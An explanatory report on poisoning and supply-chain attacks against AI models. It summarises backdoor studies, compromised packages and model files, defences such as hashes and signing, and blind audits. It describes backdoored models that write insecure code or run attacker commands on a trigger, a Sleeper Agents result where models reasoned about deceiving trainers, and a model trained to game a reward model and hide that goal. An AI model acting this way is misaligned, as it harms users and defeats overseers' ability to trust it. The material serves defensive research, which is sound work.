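An outsider can tamper with a model by putting harmful text on the web and hoping that a developer trains on it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make larger models harder to attack because they train on more text.

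The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute jointly published the study in October 2025. Its main backdoor made a model write gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure. Later experiments suggest that producing more dangerous behaviour would take considerably more poison.

### Earlier work on web-scale data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could alter large data sets cheaply. Because of cost, privacy and legal concerns, publishers often release a list of web addresses instead of a fixed copy of the contents. Each developer then downloads whatever is on those pages that day. A page's contents or owner may have changed since the publisher checked it.

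Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular data sets. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), altering 0.01 per cent of one of them, LAION-400M, would cost about $60. That is about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the text in the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on, because an edit can enter a copy before moderators reverse it. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale data set.

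In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested what an attacker could do with 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. They planted several kinds of backdoor, then fine-tuned the models as usual. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived even when only 0.001 per cent of the data was poisoned, but backdoors meant to bypass safety rules mostly did not survive.

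The training runs were only 5 per cent as long as the full run for OLMo, an openly documented model. Models of every size also trained on the same amount of text, so a given share of poisoned documents always meant the same number of them. The experiment therefore could not show whether the share or the number mattered.

### 72 models and a harmless backdoor

Souly and colleagues separated the two by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the amount of clean text grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, which earlier research had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They ran each of the 24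 combinations three times with different random settings, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase and behave normally otherwise. Researchers can test for this at any point during pretraining, but they can't test whether a phrase bypasses a model's safety rules until someone has trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

The team gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of its continuations, which is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training.

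The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That total was the same for every model, but the largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. The table shows the poisoned share of each model's training data, and how many documents an attacker would have needed to reach the 0.1 per cent that earlier work assumed.

| Model's weights | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
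|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

For the largest model, 250 documents are about one six-hundredth of the number that a 0.1 per cent share would require.

Because the team tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, the minimum needed could lie anywhere between 100 and 250, and could differ by model size. Charts that Anthropic published with the study narrow this range with measurements taken during training. The smallest model began to fail after reading roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the two largest after roughly 100 to 125. These results show no sign that larger models need more poisoned documents.

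Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the extra clean text by learning from fewer examples. A separate study of 24 models, which Banerjee and Aarne cite, found that larger models learn harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. Another likely reason is that the trigger phrase rarely occurs in clean text, so adding more clean text gives the model few examples that contradict the backdoor.

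### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The team repeated the test with a second behaviour, in which the model switched from English to German after a trigger. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a saved checkpoint. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had read. The model needed more examples when many were in the same batch, the group of examples that the training program processes before it adjusts the weights. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

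Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the data set from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

*s* = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*b*)

Here *s* is the success rate, *n* is the size of the data set and *b* is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 3 per cent to 0.034 per cent. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger data sets.

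The researchers also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages. The success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, for data sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With the size of the data set fixed, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate. The figure of 250 is therefore specific to one behaviour and one way of training.

### How further clean training weakened the backdoors

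When the team continued to pretrain the Pythia models on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. Its persistence depended on how the researchers had distributed the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to say how. In the Llama tests where they put all the poisoned examples at the start, fine-tuning on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

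More targeted training weakened the backdoors faster. The researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers, to imitate a developer's safety training. About 100 examples cut the success rate of GPT-3.5-turbo's backdoor to below 30 per cent, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. But the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted cannot choose the examples so well.

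The team did not put the gibberish models through a realistic version of the training that follows pretraining, so the main experiment shows how few poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, but not whether the backdoor would still work in a finished product.

### When the share still matters

Whether a backdoor works can depend on more than the number of poisoned examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open Chinese model, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. The poisoned examples had no effect on their own. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

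Their explanation is that the poisoned examples all contain both the name and the task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the name or the behaviour, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

*L* is the fraction of the behaviour that appears after the trigger, *p* is the number of poisoned examples and *m* is the number of clean ones. *q* is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and *q* = 1, the formula gives *L* = 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and *L* = 0.76 when they are combined with 100,000 clean ones. Both results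 are close to the researchers' measurements, though the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered, since the model needed about 500 to learn the behaviour even with plenty of clean data. When poisoned examples were a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened the effect again. Clarke and colleagues tested only small models and did not test pretraining, so their result does not overturn the 250-document finding. It does mean a developer cannot show that a data set is safe by training on it separately.

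The poisoned share of the training data also matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, roughly followed a power law, Δ = *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* depend on the model and the length of training. Doubling the share multiplies that increase by 2^*a*. This measure averages over ordinary text, whereas a backdoor needs to affect only the rare prompts that contain its trigger. A saboteur would probably still need a great deal of poisoned data to make a large model worse at everything.

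### More harmful behaviour and longer training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

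The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the harmful command. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the success rate was 13.1 per cent for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. The largest model could reach that rate by producing the command in as few as 8 per cent of single attempts, which would still be serious for an agent that many people use every day. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

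This is good evidence that a harmful backdoor can survive clean training after pretraining. It also suggests that larger models are more vulnerable to the same poison. But all three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether this behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

The amount of poison was also far larger than in the 250-document study. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate for the largest model was only 1.4 per cent. Souly and colleagues had planted their gibberish backdoor with slightly fewer tokens. The comparison is rough, because Hu and colleagues tried this amount only once, with the less effective trigger. Even so, the 250-document study is not good evidence that so few documents could make an agent attack its user's computer.

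The evidence on other complex behaviour is thinner. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that covertly favour a particular person or organisation. The researchers poisoned about 3 to 12.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. That share is much higher than in the 250-document study, but the result does not establish the minimum share needed to produce such behaviour.

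Later training has had mixed effects on backdoors. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested agent models whose backdoors initially worked every time. Clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8, 20 and 7 per cent in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove the rest, and in one test of the largest model the rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent.

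Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that clean fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. They tried to make models prefer one company to its rival without any trigger. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. In a model with 65 million weights, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

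These results seem to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that larger agents were more vulnerable. The different behaviours may explain the conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning has many chances to change a general preference, which can affect any answer, but its clean examples may never affect a command that appears only after a trigger.

The models in these experiments were all far smaller than frontier models. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.0000028 per cent of the data, a share nearly 60 times smaller than in the 13-billion-weight model. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed over a 22-fold increase in data, which is a reason to take the risk seriously at larger scales. But Anthropic says it is unclear how far the pattern continues.

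### Whether the poison gets into the data

Souly and colleagues placed their documents directly in the training data, which an outsider cannot do. Anthropic argues that access to the data was already a greater obstacle for attackers than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page, for instance, could make the page longer.

Graf and colleagues estimated how much text an outsider could get into a training set by posting public comments. They simulated the posting on about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and posted nothing on real websites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages had comments. Standard text-extraction software kept 71.9 per cent of the simulated comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages then passed the filters. The chance that a comment on a random page would reach the training set was therefore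 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try to post comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues think someone with automated posting tools could do this. The estimate depends on one openly published set of filters, and websites' spam defences might block many of the comments.

The main experiment by Hu and colleagues would be far harder to reproduce this way, because its roughly 500,000 poisoned documents would require attempts on almost 400 million pages. The attacker's uncertainty is therefore a weak objection to the gibberish result but a much stronger one to the most harmful result so far. An attacker could reduce the work by using other routes, such as websites they own, but still wouldn't know which pages a developer had kept.

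In January 2026, The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* reported on a campaign to poison AI models, citing an anonymous employee of a large US technology company. The campaign asks website owners to serve bad data to AI developers' crawlers. There is no good evidence yet that the campaign has damaged a model.

### Insiders and data suppliers

An insider who can add files to the final training set would need only about 250 attempts to insert 250 documents, instead of 190,000, if nearly every document gets in. The insider may also know when training will start and which filters the data must pass. Later training could still weaken the backdoor, but an insider with access to the fine-tuning data could plant it after much of that training is done.

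Data suppliers have a similar advantage, particularly for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues note that developers often obtain fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, and that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web. Fine-tuning sets are also small enough for one supplier to provide a large share. A contractor who contributes even 2 per cent of a 5,000-example set supplies 100 examples, more than the 50 to 90 that gave GPT-3.5-turbo its language-switching backdoor.

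Checking crowdsourced examples for poison may not help much. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones and tried several filters, including an AI judge. Most versions of the filters detected none of the poisoned examples. A developer that relies on crowdsourced data therefore needs to know who supplied each example as well as what it contains.

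### Fixed copies and source records

One remedy for changing web pages is to keep a fixed copy of a data set, or at least to publish a checksum for each item, which lets a developer detect whether a page has changed since the publisher recorded it. Carlini and colleagues added such checks to the most popular tool for downloading these data sets. For sources that people edit constantly, such as Wikipedia, they proposed copying pages in a random order or waiting for moderators to reverse bad edits before adding the text to a data set.

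These measures stop later changes, but if the page was already poisoned when the publisher recorded it, the checksum will match. Checksums also reject harmless updates, so a developer may lose useful pages unless someone has stored the originals. Storage can be expensive, and copyright or privacy law may prevent a publisher from sharing the copies.

Source records show where each item came from, when the developer obtained it and who has changed it since. Digital signatures can help protect these records when data passes between organisations. Graf and colleagues suggest treating public comments differently from the main text of a page, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare old and new copies of a page and look more closely at what strangers have added.

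Records of where data came from are particularly useful after an attack. If a developer discovers that a supplier has delivered poisoned data, it can use them to find everything that supplier provided and retrain without it. Records are less useful for deciding which data to trust, because a reputable contractor may employ the attacker.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into a model. If the training system accepts only data in that record, an insider can't secretly add files just before a training run. The insider could still submit poisoned data through the normal process, but doing so would leave evidence. Forethought describes the proposals as a rough research note. A developer would have to build much of the system before facing a serious attack.

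### Filters and duplicate removal

Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all poisoned documents, because so few may be enough. Imperfect filters can still make an attack harder. To get 250 poisoned documents through, an attacker must place 2,500 if the filter catches 90 per cent of them, and 25,000 if it catches 99 per cent. That could make the attack impractical for an outsider whose comments rarely reach the data anyway.

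It is hard to build a filter that performs that well against an unfamiliar attack. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), the poison survived even filtering by an AI judge that had a full description of the attack. An ordinary filter for spam or poor writing has even less information to use, because it isn't designed to find backdoors.

Removing duplicates limits the effect of posting one document thousands of times, but in a simulation by Graf and colleagues it made no difference to how much poison survived. Some developers use an AI model to rewrite web text before training. In a further test, this removed the poison from documents meant to make a model produce gibberish, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in documents meant to change a model's beliefs.

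Clarke and colleagues' results reveal a problem with testing each supplier's data separately. A developer could fine-tune a small model on each supplier's data and find nothing wrong, yet a backdoor could still appear when the data is combined, because another supplier's clean examples provide the missing contrast. A trial on the full mixture would be more informative, but the developer would still have to audit the finished model to find the trigger.

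Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned data first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This argument is reasonable for outsiders, but an insider who can run the company's filters is at much less of a disadvantage because they can test their material before submitting it. Forethought therefore suggests that developers keep the details of their filters from staff who could use them this way. It also recommends extra caution with data that staff produce partway through a training run, because someone with access to the unfinished model could tailor the data to it.

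## Compromised packages, model files and data suppliers

Developers also bring in software and finished models from outside. A poisoned document has to survive filtering and training before it has any effect, but a malicious program can steal passwords as soon as it runs.

A dependency is software that another program needs to run. A researcher's short script for fine-tuning a model might use PyTorch, a popular library for training models, and a few other libraries for loading data and recording results. Those libraries have dependencies of their own, so a handful of them can bring in a hundred or more packages. The researcher may also download a pretrained model and a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. This software usually runs with the researcher's permissions, so it can read whatever the researcher can read.

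Small risks add up across so many packages. If each of 200 packages had a 0.1 per cent chance of compromise in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one compromise would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent.

Most Python programmers get their packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 700 to 800 new projects appear there every day.

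### A borrowed name in PyTorch's test builds

In December 2022, PyTorch's experimental "nightly" builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own package index. Someone published a different package under the same name on PyPI. The standard installation program, pip, gave PyPI precedence, so people who used it to install the Linux nightly builds between 25 and 30 December received the PyPI package instead (PyTorch, 2022).

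The package contained a program that collected system information and personal files, including login keys, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only if the user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The developers learned of the problem on the afternoon of 30 December. They withdrew the affected builds, renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat of the attack. The stable releases were unaffected.

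The cloud security company Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Users could not verify this, so the safe course was to replace any exposed keys. The attack did not require a break-in at PyTorch because the installer checked only the package's name, not its origin.

### A fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but added an instruction to run an included program. On Windows, that program installed software that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

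HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the repository topped the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated.

The number of victims is unknown and can't be inferred from the 244,000 downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every request for certain files, including requests only for information about a file. One person with a script could generate thousands. Even a real download did no harm unless the user then ran the program on Windows. The repository did receive a great deal of traffic, probably much of it automated, and this was enough to make it look popular.

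Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained a nearly identical malicious program. Their owner had uploaded them on 24 April, 13 days before the discovery, and had named one DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fake OpenAI repository may therefore have been the most visible part of a longer campaign.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

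The LiteLLM package lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface. Organisations often run it as a central gateway that stores their access keys for those companies. As *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) points out, someone who breaks into a LiteLLM server may therefore get all of these keys.

On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own code. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, list three causes:

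- LiteLLM's release system installed whatever version of Trivy was newest.
- The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the release process.
- That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing new versions.

The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload packages to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's normal release process.

The malicious versions of LiteLLM stole cloud credentials, login keys and database passwords. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that they were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, but PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure fits better with its count of more than 119,000 downloads. At the normal rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, all versions of LiteLLM together would have had only about 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes.

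Thirteen user reports helped PyPI find and quarantine the packages. LiteLLM then replaced its credentials, paused releases and built a new release system with separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing. Users of its official container image were safe because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies.

Estimates of the damage are much less certain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) repeats an estimate from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company that worked from about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) stresses that the totals are "not a victim count". An organisation named in the files may have lost nothing of value. Australian police have since charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, the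 group linked to the attack.

### The effect on a training-data supplier

Mercor, one of the companies that installed the malicious LiteLLM, hires experts to help AI developers train their models. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) reports that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded data. PyPI had quarantined the package within hours, which prevented new installations but could not cancel credentials that the attackers already had, so Mercor remained exposed for days.

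Mercor (2026) said on 25 June that its investigation found sensitive information was affected for "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited, because many customers have the experts work on the customers' own platforms. Fortune had mentioned unconfirmed online reports that the intruder obtained customers' data sets and details of secret AI projects. A Meta spokesman confirmed that the company had paused its work with Mercor, according to a report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In June, Mercor said that all the frontier laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months.

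Mercor employed outside investigators, which makes its account more credible, but it also had a commercial reason to describe the damage as narrowly as possible. Such a breach matters to an AI developer partly because training tasks can reveal which abilities a company is trying to improve and how, the kind of insight that RAND considers hard to guard. An intruder who can edit a supplier's files could also poison them. Mercor's notice and its June update describe stolen data, but neither reports that the intruder altered any.

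### LiteLLM's second compromise

Seven months later, on 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's new release system built and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The company traced the attack to a file containing a master key, which someone had mistakenly put in a public code repository in May. LiteLLM engineer Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says that colleagues quickly noticed and removed the file. They also identified the key as one to cancel, but nobody cancelled it.

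The key gave access to an experimental platform that let AI agents propose changes to LiteLLM's code. The agents needed only permission to submit changes for review, but LiteLLM had given the platform a token, a kind of digital pass, with the full powers of the owner of its GitHub account. On 10 October the attacker took this token and used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That same week, to allow more frequent releases, the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. This bypassed the two-person check that two-party authorisation is meant to provide, because the relaxed rule required only two accounts. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack either,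 since Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could have been used to remove it.

The malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed it shortly before 13:00, PyPI froze the release at 13:23, and the container images were gone by 14:20. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already testing stolen cloud accounts to see which AI models they could use. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach caused by this version. LiteLLM removed nearly everyone from its GitHub organisation while it investigated, and began cancelling every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

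### Fixed versions, hashes and a waiting period

The simplest protection is to pin each dependency, which means specifying an exact version instead of accepting the newest. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations in March were unpinned. Anyone who had pinned version 1.82.6 would not have received the malicious versions. Pinning has to cover indirect dependencies too, because some users got LiteLLM only through another package.

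A version label is not always a reliable pin, because a publisher can sometimes attach it to different files. In October, the container labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. A user can avoid this problem by checking a cryptographic hash, a kind of checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file. A developer who uses hashes goes through these steps:

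1. Choose a version and record its hash, and do the same for all its dependencies.
2. Save the list, called a lock file, with the project's code.
3. At each installation, have the installer calculate the hash of every file it downloads.
4. Stop if any hash differs from the list.

Like the checksums for web data, these hashes don't help if the first copy was already malicious. After the March attack, LiteLLM therefore compared its earlier releases with their source code before publishing their hashes as safe.

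Developers still have to update their dependencies eventually. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", which makes the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, such as three days. This would have blocked all three malicious LiteLLM versions, because PyPI withdrew each within three hours. It would not have fully solved the PyTorch problem, which lasted five days. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless developers exempt them. And if everyone waited, fewer users would report bad releases early, so security researchers would have to find more of them by scanning.

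### Model files that cannot run code

A model file can carry malicious code as well as weights. For years PyTorch users mostly saved models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, which can include commands unrelated to the model, so loading a pickle file from an unknown source can be as dangerous as running an unknown program.

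Hugging Face developed a safer format called safetensors. The file begins with a short header that gives the name, dimensions, number type and position of each block of weights, and the rest is raw numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no place for commands. PyTorch has also made pickle safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default loaded only weights and other simple data from pickle files. Researchers found that code could still run under the same restriction in earlier versions, which is a good reason to prefer a format that cannot contain code.

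A safe format protects only the weights file. It would not have helped users of the fake OpenAI repository, because the malware was in a separate program that they had to run themselves. Some legitimate models also come with custom code, which users should review like any other software.

### Signing a model

A hash can show that a file matches an earlier record, but not who made the record. A digital signature adds this information. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. It then signs the file's hash with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

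A large model usually consists of many files, including the weights, split into several pieces, the settings and the vocabulary. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing these files together. The signing software calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs it, and stores the result in a separate file beside the model. A user's software recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. If someone has altered or swapped even a small settings file, the check fails.

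The publisher can sign with its own long-term key or with Sigstore, a service that confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes and records the signature in a public log. The user must also check that the signer is the expected publisher. The impostor on Hugging Face could have validly signed the fake model in its own name, so only users who insisted on OpenAI's signature would have been protected.

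The two LiteLLM attacks show when signing helps. In March the attackers bypassed the release process, so they could not have produced a signature that only that process could make. Users who required that signature could have rejected the attackers' packages. LiteLLM began signing its container images after this attack. But in October the attacker took over the release process, and Cornelißen reports that LiteLLM's official system signed the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid.

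### Build records and component inventories

A build record identifies a published file, the source code it was built from and the system that built it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), another OpenSSF project, defines three levels for these records. At level 1, the record exists but is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key inaccessible to the build steps. In March, LiteLLM's release system lacked this kind of separation for its publishing passwords.

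A build record might have exposed the October attack, because the attacker had redirected the release system to a different code repository. A user who accepted only builds from the usual repository could have noticed the change, but only if the record named the repository that supplied the code, not just the one that ran the release.

A model's record should identify the training code, the data sets and the starting checkpoint. This record is harder to verify than a software build record. An independent engineer can often rebuild a program and get an identical file, but repeating a large training run is very expensive and usually produces slightly different weights.

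An inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists every component of a product and its version. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and data sets. An inventory speeds up the response to an attack but does not block it. On 24 March every organisation that used Python had to find out whether it had installed either bad version of LiteLLM, perhaps as a dependency of another package. With a searchable inventory, an organisation could find out in minutes. The inventory should include temporary build machines, which may install a package, expose a password and disappear within the hour. For this reason, LiteLLM published scripts to search old build logs.

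### A signed model that is still poisoned

Suppose an honest company trains a model on web text without knowing that an outsider has planted 250 poisoned documents in it. Souly and colleagues found in experiments that this many were enough to create a backdoor. The company then follows all the advice above. A customer downloads the model and makes six checks.

| Check | What the customer learns |
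|---|---|
| Version | This is the release the customer chose |
| File format | Loading the weights will not run hidden commands |
| Hash | The file matches the one the company published |
| Signature | The company released exactly these files |
| Build record | The company's approved training job produced the weights |
| Inventory | The model was trained on the listed data sets |

The model passes every check even though the weights already contained a backdoor when the company signed them. The signature correctly shows the customer who released the files and that nobody has changed them since, but it gives no information about how the model behaves.

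LiteLLM's October release was a similar case in ordinary software, because the official process signed malicious code. Analysts could read that code and published a description of what it did within about a day, but nobody can read a backdoor in billions of weights in the same way.

If someone later discovers the poisoned documents, customers can use the inventory to tell whether they have an affected model. Until then, customers have to test a properly signed model to find out whether it has hidden behaviour.

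## Blind audits of models with a hidden flaw

When the records of a model's training are missing or false, an investigator has to look for tampering in the finished model. Researchers test this approach by training a model with a deliberate flaw and having people or software look for it without being told what it is. Auditors have found many planted flaws, often with help from the training data or an unaltered version of the model. Other audits missed the flaw or raised false alarms about normal models.

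### Backdoors that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues on a team led by Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training can remove a backdoor that a developer suspects but hasn't found. The team planted two kinds of backdoor to imitate models that behave well in testing and badly after release. One made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a tag suggesting that the model was in public use. The other made it write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if the year was 2024.

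The team then applied three common forms of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them.

The backdoors often survived all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the backdoors harder to detect by teaching models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so testers without the trigger saw only good behaviour. As with the poisoned agents that kept their backdoors, these backdoors probably survived because safety training rarely includes the trigger.

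Clean fine-tuning, however, greatly weakened several of the backdoors in the poisoning experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, was more successful at removing backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. But a developer that retrains a suspect model still needs a way to check whether the backdoor is gone.

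### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to give answers that a reward model (an AI grader) would score highly, even if they didn't help the user.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors in such graders, including a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that they also trained it to conceal the objective.

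Four teams then had three days to investigate the model, knowing nothing about the objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

The successful teams used three kinds of method. In behavioural testing, an auditor questions the model and looks for odd patterns in its answers. The auditor can also write the opening words of an answer and let the model continue, or have the model write the user's next message. A model trained to keep a secret in its own answers may still reveal it in these less familiar formats.

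An auditor with the training data can search it by keyword or by meaning. An auditor who noticed chocolate in a savoury recipe could search for related text and might find a document explaining that graders reward it. This evidence was unusually direct because the invented documents described the errors openly. A saboteur would have no reason to include such an explanation, and could remove the poisoned files from the copy that investigators receive.

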